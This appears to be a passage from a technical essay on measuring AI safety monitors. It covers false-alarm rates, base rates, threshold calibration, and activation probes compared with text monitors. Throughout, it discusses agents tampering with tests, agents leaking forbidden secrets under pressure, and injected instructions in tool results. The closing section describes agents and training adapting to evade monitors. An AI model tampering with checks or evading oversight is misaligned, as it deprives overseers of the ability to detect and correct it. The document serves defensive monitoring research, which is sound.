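p ≤ chance of at least one alarm ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor raises a false alarm on a fraction p of steps in honest runs, and each run has n steps, the chance that an honest run raises at least one alarm is between p and np. It is p if all the alarms fall in a few runs where every step raises one, and np if no run has more than one alarm. With a 1% rate per step and 50 steps, between 1% and 50% of honest runs would raise an alarm. More data on single steps cannot narrow this range, so the engineers have to score whole runs.

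They could guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1% per 50-step run by allowing only 0.02% per step, since 50 × 0.02% = 1%. This bound holds even if false alarms at different steps are correlated. But if false alarms tend to occur in the same runs, the limit makes the alarm threshold much stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses tampering it could have caught.

Some recent work already counts false alarms per run. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns that an agent is about to fail, defines its false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs with an alert. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) similarly flag a whole output if any step crosses the threshold.

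In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a text classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before the harness executes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. A fast filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and a slower check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, which reduces the number of checks per session but would also let test tampering through.

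If the errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% per action means that 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions contain at least one wrong block. Anthropic concedes that this would be a serious problem if every wrong block ended the session. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The per-action rate therefore measures how often the agent has to retry, which takes little effort. Demands on human attention, which is scarcer, have to be measured per session. Three wrong blocks in a row should be rare, but more common than independence would imply, because an agent may respond to a block by trying something similar.

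A false alarm rate per action is also a poor guide to the rate per session at a particular customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 independent checks. The 0.4% came from different users and an earlier version of the classifier, so someone would have to review Gusto's blocks to find out how many were wrong.

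### Why most alarms are false when misconduct is rare

Earlier examples assumed that the company's agent tampers in 1% of its runs. Suppose that a better model does so in only one run in 10,000, and that the company makes a million runs a year. The monitor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, both measured per run. It catches 80 of the 100 tampering runs and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here

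80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

A reviewer would find one case of tampering in every 126 alarms. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all runs that are bad, the general formula is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The table applies it to a million runs with a true positive rate of 80%.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
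| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every tampering run instead of 80% would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, while still catching 80%, would raise precision to 7.4%. Mistaking a per-step false positive rate for a per-run rate matters even more. If the engineers had measured their 1% per step, and honest runs had 50 independent steps, the monitor would flag about 395,000 honest runs, and about one alarm in 4,900 would be real.

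Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and also flags 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless records, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expected that at this higher rate the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms, even with enough time to investigate every one.

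*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says it is still unclear how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a detector for malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced these to the base rate. The developers still preferred having analysts sift through false alarms to missing real attacks.

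Their preference is defensible, and it supports using an imperfect monitor to flag runs for review. A reviewer who picks the company's runs at random reads an average of 10,000 for each case of tampering, while one who reads only flagged runs reads 126. A more careful automatic check could also dismiss most false alarms before a person sees them, as the second stage does in Claude Code.

However, the company doesn't know its base rate, which is hard to measure. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no tampering, the base rate could still be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This monitor's precision would be 7.4% at the first rate and 0.08% at the second. The false positive rate is much easier to measure, because honest runs are plentiful.

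### Setting a threshold that keeps to a limit

Suppose the engineers want alarms on at most 1% of honest runs. They score 100 honest runs that they did not use for training, called the calibration set, and put the threshold at the highest score, so none of the 100 raises an alarm. But the set may happen to contain no run with a very high score, in which case the threshold is too low.

The risk of this is easy to calculate. Let α be the limit, and let c be the score that exactly a share α of all honest runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m calibration runs score below c. Each run does so with probability 1 − α, so if the runs are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. With 100 runs and a 1% limit, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. To reduce the chance of failure to δ, the engineers need

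(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and therefore m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Limit on false alarms | Independent honest runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Confirming that a monitor's false-alarm rate is no higher than α takes roughly 3/α honest runs. For nearly half of its alarms to be real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 honest runs to confirm.

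These are the smallest numbers that permit any threshold at all, and they permit only the highest calibration score. With more runs, the engineers can use a lower threshold and catch more tampering. If they put it at the r-th highest score, it is too low whenever fewer than r of the m runs score above c. The chance of this is

Σ C(m, j)·αʲ·(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of m. The engineers take the largest r for which this chance is at most δ. With 100 runs and a 5% limit, r is 2. Only one of the 100 calibration runs then raises an alarm, although 5% of 100 is five. The stricter threshold is the price of being 95% sure.

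Statisticians used this method before anyone applied it to language models. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes it as a modification of the usual approach of taking the plain percentile of the calibration scores. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives the same minimum sample size for classifiers that can return no decision.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents. It takes only the highest step score from each successful run in the calibration set and sets the threshold using these maxima. This accounts for false alarms accumulating over a run, because each maximum already reflects the number of steps in the run and the dependence between them. If there are too few calibration runs for the chosen limit, the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an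 alarm.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer honest runs. Schirmer and colleagues compare the method with one that keeps the false positive rate under the limit on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. By their formula, 99 honest runs are enough for a 1% limit. But the company draws only one calibration set, and with 99 runs there is a 37% chance that the monitor's false positive rate will be above 1%. The weaker guarantee is reasonable if a few extra alarms do little harm, as in a review queue. For automatic blocking, the company would want the stronger one.

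For both guarantees, the sample size is the number of independent alarm units. If the unit is a run, 299 steps from six runs count as six cases at most, and ten attempts at one task may count as little more than one. Mislabeled runs can also raise the threshold, because the few highest scores determine it. If one of the 299 "honest" runs is really tampering and has the highest score, the threshold rises to that score and the monitor misses all tampering that scores lower. When tampering is rare, the engineers can guard against this by taking a few thousand random runs from shadow running, reviewing only those with the highest scores, and removing any that turn out to be tampering.

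### What happened when Gao fixed the thresholds in advance

A monitor can fail at this stage because the engineers have too few good cases to set a threshold, because good and bad cases overlap too much at the threshold they are allowed to use, or because new cases differ from the calibration cases. Gao's audit contains an example of each.

He trained each monitor on one set of cases, set its thresholds on another with 95% confidence, and then applied them unchanged to test cases. A case was good if the event the monitor predicted did not occur.

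| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Good cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Whether a request is high-stakes | One request | 69 |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instruction found in a tool result | Ten attempts at one case | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent working in a browser will fail at its task | One type of task, in several versions | 23 |

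The monitors in the results below used only activations. On AgentDojo, Gao's main monitor read the last token before the agent's next response, and a secondary one averaged over the whole request to the model.

| Setting | AUROC | False alarms at the 5% limit | Bad cases caught | False alarms at the 10% limit | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
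| Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor had only 23 calibration cases. It needed 29 for a 10% false-alarm limit and 59 for a 5% limit, so it abstained at both. Gao does not count the absence of false alarms on the test as a success, because the monitor could not raise any alarms. The test set also held less independent data than its 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs suggest, since it had only 28 independent types of task with good cases.

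Refusals had plenty of calibration cases, and the monitor kept false alarms within both the 5% and 10% limits. At the 5% limit, it caught 72% of refusals. Setting the threshold at the plain percentile, without the allowance for confidence, would have raised that only to 75%. Most of the misses therefore came from overlap between the scores of good and bad cases, which more calibration cases would not remove. At the 10% limit, the plain percentile would have caught 81% of refusals but raised false alarms on 11.4% of good cases.

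The cause is less clear for high-stakes requests. Gao had only 69 calibration cases, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest calibration score, and only 1% of good test cases exceeded it. More calibration cases might have justified a lower threshold that caught more. Adding text features raised detection at the 10% limit to 74%, below the 80% that Gao required.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that a method for controlling false alarms cannot make up for a poor score. They monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems with two different scores, one from a separate model that checks each step and one from the solver's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the checking model's score caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

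On AgentDojo, the threshold did not keep false alarms within the 10% limit on new cases. Gao's main monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 good cases (18.7%). The text monitor and the combined monitor each did so on 15 (20.0%), so the problem was not specific to activations. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the main monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The agent, the kind of attack and the software were the same, but the users' tasks were new, and that change was apparently enough to push the false alarm rate above the limit.

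The most striking case is the secondary AgentDojo monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% limit. Part of the reason is that the AUROC ranks single attempts, while the threshold is based on the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case, out of as many as ten. Good cases often contain one high score, which pushes the threshold up. The company would see the same effect if its agent retried failed tasks and its reviewers counted alarms per task.

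Gao's results also depend heavily on having ten attempts per case. When he recalculated them with one attempt per case, only four of the ten sets of attempts had enough good cases to set a threshold at the 5% limit. All ten had enough at the 10% limit, but the share of bad cases that the combined monitor caught ranged from 0 to 96% across the sets. Each set contained few bad cases, so some of this variation is due to chance.

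The ten-attempt rates also differ from ordinary false positive and true positive rates in that one case can count toward both. This happened with 31 of the 82 test cases, which had both safe and harmful attempts. The figures therefore describe a system that makes all ten attempts even if the monitor raises an alarm.

A monitor can also meet its limit on average while one group of tasks gets most of the false alarms. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised two false alarms on AgentDojo, both on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its false positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. The company's monitor could meet a 1% limit across all runs with a rate of 10% in one repository and almost zero elsewhere. Setting a separate threshold for each repository would require 299 independent honest runs from each. With 20 repositories and 95% confidence in each threshold, there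 would still be a 64% chance that at least one repository exceeds its limit, if the errors are independent.

This is thin evidence about how activation monitors perform in general. The monitored models were small, with three and seven billion parameters in the refusal and AgentDojo settings, and none of the four settings involved a coding agent. Gao tested only one layer in both agent settings, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. AgentDojo also had only 38 bad cases, below Gao's minimum of 40. The main monitor caught two of them, so its true detection rate at the 5% limit could be anywhere from 0.6% to 18%. For high-stakes requests and refusals, Gao had seen earlier results on the same data before he designed the audit. He does not claim to estimate how often such monitors fail. However, the sample-size formula applies to coding agents as much as to any other system.

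### Starting with a fixed number of reviews

The company can avoid much of this difficulty if it only wants to select runs for review. A million runs a year is about 2,740 a day. If reviewers read the 27 highest-scoring runs each day, they read about 1% of all runs however the scores are distributed, and the company has no threshold to certify. It could start using the monitor this way as soon as the monitor ranks runs better than chance, and the reviews would supply labelled cases for setting a threshold later.

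With a fixed number of reviews per day, reviewers read 27 runs whether the agent tampered in 100 that day or in none. A fixed number also doesn't work for blocking, because the harness has to block a step before it runs, and which steps were the day's riskiest isn't known until the day ends.

To use the monitor for blocking, the engineers would have to set a threshold on whole runs and then test it on later runs in shadow mode. Suppose they have certified a false-alarm limit of 1%, which allows about 20 false alarms in the next 2,000 runs, but 50 of those runs raise an alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, tampering is very unlikely to explain the other 30. The engineers can therefore tell that the limit doesn't hold on the later runs before they read any transcripts.

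Detection is harder to measure with shadow running, because those 2,000 runs would contain only 0.2 tampering runs on average. The engineers need to get tampering runs from elsewhere. By the same formula, the monitor must catch every one of 14 independent tampering runs before they can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 80% of such runs. If it misses any, they need more than 14.

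## Whether activations add anything to reading the text

Suppose the company's probe catches all 14 of those tampering runs and stays within its false-alarm limit. A monitor that reads only the transcript might catch all 14 too, and the company could keep using it after switching to a closed model. The engineers therefore need to know what the activations add to the transcript. There is a simple argument that in principle they add nothing.

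### The information argument

Gao states the argument formally. Let O be everything visible at the moment the monitor gives its score, A the activation at that moment, and Y the event to predict, such as tampering at the next step. The argument has three premises:

1. The model computes A from O by a fixed function, A = f(O), which its weights determine.
2. The text monitor sees all of O.
3. The text monitor may apply any rule to O, however complicated.

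A probe applies some rule h to the activation, so its score is h(A) = h(f(O)), which is also a rule applied to O. For every probe there is therefore a text monitor that gives the same score in every case, and the best text monitor is at least as accurate as the best probe. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that someone who already knows O learns nothing more about Y from A.

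A is still a fixed function of O even though the model picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Before the pick, neither the text nor the activations contain the outcome, and afterwards the token is in the text. If the agent would tamper in 30% of continuations from a certain point, no monitor, whether it reads text or activations, can tell at that point which continuation will follow. Sampling does make the labels noisy, because a single continuation is weak evidence of what the agent was likely to do. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who tested monitors on nine tasks about models' reasoning, therefore base some of their labels on 30 or 50 continuations from the same point.

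In practice, the text monitor often does not see everything. OpenAI's internal text monitor receives the agent's reasoning, but a provider may hide that reasoning from customers, and a log may keep only the first lines of a long test output. Activations still reflect the missing text, so a probe can outperform the text monitor by recovering words that the monitor never received. Ivanova and colleagues call this text inversion, and treat it as a way of cheating in tasks that hide the beginning of a model's reasoning and ask about its properties. The advantage is real for a company that cannot obtain the missing text, but a company whose own logs cut the text off should first try the text monitor on complete logs.

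The least realistic premise is that the reader has unlimited ability. To apply the rule h(f(O)), a text monitor would have to run the agent's model or find a shortcut to the same answer, and real text monitors have limited skill, training data and compute. For example, the model with the planted defect wrote insecure code when its prompt mentioned 2024. The year was visible in the prompt, but a reader who had never seen the model misbehave had no reason to find it suspicious. The activations separated the two groups of questions without any examples of insecure code.

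The argument therefore limits what a good result can prove, but probes can still be useful. If a probe outperforms a text monitor given the same text, the result shows that this monitor missed something, but not that the activations contain a secret intention absent from the text.

### What makes a comparison fair

A probe can beat a text monitor for reasons that have nothing to do with activations. The engineers have to rule out several of them:

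| What should match | A mismatch that would favour the probe |
|---|---|
| Cases | The engineers score the probe on short runs and the text monitor on all runs |
| Labels | The labels record weakened tests, but the engineers ask the text monitor whether the run looks suspicious |
| Moment in the run | The text monitor reads up to step 46, and the probe reads an activation from the edit at step 47 |
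| Visible text | The text monitor gets the agent's messages without the tool results |
| Training | The probe learns from 200 labelled runs and the text monitor from none |
| Tuning | The engineers try 40 layers for the probe and one prompt for the text monitor |

The monitors being compared rarely use the same amount of compute, because a linear probe needs far less than a language model. The engineers should state how much each monitor used, so that readers don't assume the more accurate one also gives more accuracy per unit of compute.

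Two text monitors are needed because they answer different questions. An untrained language-model judge shows what the company could have without labelling anything. A text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from those labels. The simplest is a bag-of-words classifier. It counts the words and short phrases in a transcript, gives more weight to those that are rare across transcripts, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. With both, the engineers can split the probe's lead over the judge into two parts:

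probe − judge = (probe − trained classifier) + (trained classifier − judge)

Evaluators who leave out the trained text classifier see only the monitor's total gain over the judge, and may credit all of it to activations. Including the classifier separates the gain due to training from the gain due to activations, but only approximately, because the classifier and the judge differ in more than their training. A bag-of-words classifier also ignores word order, so a better text classifier trained on the same labels could reduce the share credited to activations.

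The engineers also need a confidence interval for the difference between the two monitors' results. They can draw a new sample from their test runs, with replacement, several thousand times. Each time, they calculate both monitors' results on the same sample and subtract one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences gives the interval. If it includes zero, the engineers have not shown a gain, although there may still be one.

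### The same calls scored three ways

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) compares a probe with both kinds of text monitor. In the experiment, an agent has to read a file and write a short report. The file contains a secret, such as a software deployment token, that the operator has forbidden the agent to share. A second agent on the same message channel keeps asking for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. The target agent often refuses several times and then gives in. A call to the target's model counts as a leak if its output contains the exact secret, so labelling requires no judgement.

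Three monitors score each call before the target writes anything. A linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the input. Jev, a commercial model not trained on these labels, reads the conversation and returns the probability that the next reply will contain the secret. A bag-of-words classifier is trained on the same labelled calls as the probe. Raghav masked the secret in the text that Jev and the classifier read. He also compared each leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round. Leaks tend to come early, so a monitor could otherwise do well just by giving early calls higher scores.

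| AUROC | Qwen3-32B, new scenarios | gpt-oss-20b, new scenarios | Qwen3-32B, new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, untrained | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Trained bag-of-words classifier | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Probe minus classifier (95% interval) | 0.035 (0.004 to 0.076) | 0.043 (0.002 to 0.080) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |

In the new episodes, which reuse familiar scenarios, the probe leads Jev by 0.23. The trained classifier, which counts words, accounts for 0.21 of that lead. A study without the classifier would have reported the full 0.23 as the advantage of activations over text.

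On Qwen3-32B in new scenarios, the classifier scored 0.93 when it read only the latest message but 0.71 when it read the whole conversation. If Raghav had tested only the whole-conversation version, the probe's lead would have been 0.25 instead of 0.035. He reports the stronger version for each model.

Jev's 0.40 on gpt-oss-20b is worse than chance. When Raghav compared all calls without grouping them, Jev reached 0.86. This was because it gave high scores to calls under pressure from the other agent, and pressure leads to leaks. Within the same scenario and round, every call faces that pressure, and Jev ranked the calls that leaked lower than those that didn't. Reversing its scores would have given only 0.60.

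A small difference in AUROC may matter at the threshold a company uses. In the new Qwen3-32B episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls while flagging 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target never gave in. Jev caught 10 while flagging 4.8%. The trained classifier also caught fewer leaks than the probe when both flagged the same share of calls, although the size of that gap is uncertain with only 38 leaks.

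The gpt-oss-20b model reasons in text before it replies, so Raghav could test whether monitors do better when they read that reasoning. Jev reached an AUROC of 0.60 and GPT-5-nano, a small language model, reached 0.36, while a probe on the same reasoning tokens reached 0.93. Missing text can't explain this gap, since the monitors saw all the reasoning up to any mention of the secret. But unlike the probe, neither monitor was trained on the labels, and the bag-of-words classifier did not read the reasoning, so this comparison again can't separate the effect of training on labels from the effect of using activations.

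All six scenarios share one template, which probably helps a classifier that counts words. In varied coding work, the same leak or tampering can be worded in many ways, so the probe's lead over that classifier might be larger. Raghav leaves open whether the two would perform as similarly outside such templates.

### Comparisons without a trained text classifier

Two other studies of agents' work contain useful comparisons but leave out the classifier needed to separate the effect of the labels from that of the activations. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wiryadi (2026) uses an open model to review code that another agent might have written. A probe on a reviewer is a text monitor, so the study compares reading the reviewer's activations with asking the same reviewer for an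 answer.

Wiryadi trained a linear probe for each of five reviewers on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. The training pairs covered four types of flaw. He then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing a single function. A method succeeds on a pair if it gives the vulnerable version the higher score, so guessing succeeds half the time. When he asked a reviewer whether the code was vulnerable, he used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

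| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Asked without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Asked with examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Asked to reason first | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

The probe has the highest figure for every reviewer, but its lead over asking the reviewer to reason first is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The largest failure was in the reviewers' written answers, which were the same word for the vulnerable function and its repair in 72–97% of cases and so usually couldn't rank the pair. A company that already uses a language model as a reviewer could improve its ranking just by reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, if the provider makes it available.

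The probe had labelled pairs to learn from, while the prompts had at most a few examples. DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is far enough below 50% to suggest that its answers contain information but tend to be reversed. Unless ties account for the low figure, reversing the answers would give about 66%, more than the probe's 61%, and labelled examples would have revealed this. Wiryadi did not train a classifier on the text of the same pairs. Such a classifier might do even better, or might fail on new types of flaw.

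*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) compares two ways of reading activations to predict, before an agent acts, whether it needs to call a tool and how risky the next tool call will be. The probes read either the raw activations or the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. A person can look up what kinds of text activate a feature, which may help explain an alarm.

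| Accuracy on new steps | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, sparse features | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool is needed | 81.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Low, medium or high risk | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.3% | 88.5% |

The probe using sparse features was between 4 and 10 percentage points less accurate than the one using raw activations. The published tables for GPT-OSS list slightly different numbers of steps for the two probes, so the cases do not match exactly. On a second dataset, without retraining, the raw probe did better in three of four comparisons and the sparse probe in one. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because they want evidence that an auditor can inspect.

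In the test of the sparse version on GPT-OSS, the probe classified risk correctly 90.3% of the time, but labelling every tool call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. A text classifier would also be a natural comparison, because the risk labels come from keywords in tool names, and the agent's context often contains a request, such as to send an email, that makes the next tool easy to guess. Without that comparison, the results show only that activations contain information about tool use, which Gao calls representation accessibility.

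### Tasks that language-model judges find hard

Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which a language model reading another model's reasoning does badly. They compared linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes with a bag-of-words classifier and several versions of a GPT-5.2 judge, some with a few labelled examples in the prompt. For most tasks, they measured

TPR × (1 − FPR)

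which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for a monitor that always answers "yes".

The trained methods beat the judges on six of the nine tasks. The bag-of-words classifier, one of the trained methods, and the attention probe were both significantly above chance across the seven main tasks, even on data unlike their training data. No method was best on every task, and the judges were competitive or better on several.

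One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would finish its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The model often reaches an answer and then checks it repeatedly, so the text can look finished long before the reasoning ends. A point in the reasoning counted as a "yes" if at least 45 of 50 continuations stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, and as a "no" if at least 45 ran beyond 200. The researchers balanced the two groups for length because later points are more likely to be near the end.

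All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles after training on other subjects. The judges did worse than chance on the product measure, mainly because they nearly always expected the model to stop. One version answered "yes" to 97% of cases when the correct share was 50%, and the same version with a few examples added answered "yes" to all of them. Training on labels can correct such a bias. Ivanova and colleagues used one model with a handful of prompts, and they do not claim that every language-model judge would fail. Since the bag-of-words classifier also far outperformed the judges here, the judges' failure is not evidence that the information was only in the activations.

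### The gains in Gao's audit

Gao compared activations with text classifiers that were stronger than an untrained judge. For high-stakes requests, he trained the classifier on word features. For refusals and the two agent settings, he trained it on word features and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the same text. The table gives the change in detection rate when he used activations alone or combined them with the text features, at thresholds he fixed in advance.

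| Setting | Monitor compared with text | Gain at the 5% limit, in percentage points | Gain at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Activations alone | 12.3 (−3.9 to 36.3) | −2.0 (−15.2 to 17.0) |
| High-stakes requests | Activations and text | 26.5 (15.3 to 42.7) | 7.6 (−1.9 to 22.1) |
| Refusals | Activations alone | 10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.5) |
| Refusals | Activations and text | 10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) | 4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) |
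| AgentDojo | Activations and text | −2.6 (−7.9 to 0) | 0 |

Refusals provide the best evidence that adding activations can improve a capable text monitor. The combined monitor outperformed the text monitor at both limits and raised fewer false alarms. On requests that did not appear in the training data, the gain was still 8.3 points at the 5% limit (interval 4.9 to 11.7). A refusal is also the monitored model's next action, which depends on tendencies that another model can only estimate from the request.

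On AgentDojo, where an agent may follow an attacker's instruction, activations added nothing. Gao had seen a warning of this in the training data, where adding activations changed the AUROC by −0.014 (interval −0.034 to 0.004), but ran the test as planned. At the 5% limit, no monitor caught more than two of the 38 bad cases, too few for a useful comparison. At the more informative 10% limit, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same 22 cases. On the browser tasks in ST-WebAgentBench, Gao could not set a threshold, and adding activations raised the AUROC by only 0.02 (interval −0.01 to 0.06).

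The largest gain was over word features alone, but the strength of the comparator may not explain the differences in results, because the four settings also differ in their tasks, models and labels. The results also don't show which monitor performs better for the compute it uses, because the Qwen forecasts took far more compute than a probe.

### When a probe that is no more accurate is still useful

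A probe that performs only as well as a language-model judge may be worth having because it takes less compute per run. Gao found that recording the layer he used added no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time. But a bag-of-words classifier also takes little compute, and it works on the transcripts of a closed model. If it performs as well as the company's probe, low compute use is no reason to prefer the probe.

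A probe might also need fewer labels than the text classifier. The engineers could train both on 25, 50, 100 and 200 labelled runs and compare them at each size. If the probe performed as well with 50 runs as the classifier did with 200, it would save 150 labels, even if the two performed equally well with 200. Gao points out that a comparison at only one size cannot show this.

An earlier alarm matters if the company wants to block actions. Kramár and colleagues say probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than text-based classifiers. How much earlier depends on the text monitor. A filter on the agent's output can run only after the output exists, and a judge takes time to read. But Raghav's bag-of-words classifier, like his probe, scored each call before the agent wrote anything. The probe also gave little advance warning. When Raghav tested whether the probe could predict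 a leak in the next call instead of the current one, its AUROC in new scenarios fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on Qwen3-32B and from 0.91 to 0.62 on gpt-oss-20b.

Finally, two equally accurate monitors can miss different cases. Suppose that out of 100 tampering runs, the company's text monitor catches 70 and its probe catches 60, each with false alarms on 1% of honest runs. If the text monitor catches all of the probe's 60, engineers who review every run flagged by either monitor will still find only 70. If 20 of the 60 are among the 30 that the text monitor missed, they will find 90. But the two monitors together may flag up to 2% of honest runs, so the engineers should compare the pair with the text monitor alone, set to a threshold that produces the same total number of false alarms. If the text monitor alone then catches 90, the probe has added nothing.

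Text and activations seem to miss different requests in Gao's high-stakes data, since using both caught more of them at the 5% limit than using either alone. Raghav's results don't test whether one monitor finds leaks that the other misses, because he halted the agent only if the probe and a text monitor both flagged a call, and requiring agreement can only remove alarms. With thresholds adjusted to halt at most one in twenty of the episodes without a leak, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, against 10 for the probe alone.

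In a separate analysis, Raghav added the probe's score to a text monitor's score to predict whether a leak would occur in the current round or the next. Adding the probe raised the AUROC by 0.11 (interval 0.03 to 0.20) when the text monitor was GPT-5-nano, and by 0.05 (interval −0.01 to 0.12) when it was Jev, the stronger monitor on this question. A probe that helps a weak text monitor may therefore add little to a better one, so the company should test its probe alongside the text monitor it would run.

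## Whether the monitor holds when something adapts to it

The company's engineers have so far tested the monitor by collecting runs, fixing a threshold and counting errors. Those runs would have been the same if they had built a different monitor or none. Once a monitor is in use, its alarms have consequences, and whatever those consequences affect may change in response. The monitor can then miss a larger share of tampering even though nobody has altered it.

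### What can adapt

| What adapts | What it can learn from | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Which requests end in a block | A developer keeps changing a request until a run goes through |
| The author of text that the agent reads | Whether earlier texts had the intended effect | An outsider plants an instruction in a software library's documentation |
| The agent | Messages from the harness about blocked actions | The agent looks for another way to finish its task |
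| A training process | Rewards that depend on the monitor's alarms | The company fine-tunes the agent on runs that the monitor did not flag |

Adaptation can happen without bad intent, but it requires some feedback. A developer whose legitimate run is falsely blocked has good reason to try again, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. A block gives the agent information immediately, whereas a monitor that only sends finished runs to a review queue gives it none during the run. Monitoring activations instead of text does not remove the problem. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that language models can alter what activation monitors read, though imperfectly.

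A fixed test set measures none of this. Write miss(M, D) for the share of bad cases from a source D that monitor M fails to flag. A test set estimates this for a source that would be the same whatever M was. The company needs to know

miss(M, D(M))

where D(M) stands for the cases that users, outside authors, the agent and any training produce once M is running. More data from D makes the first quantity more precise but says nothing about the second.

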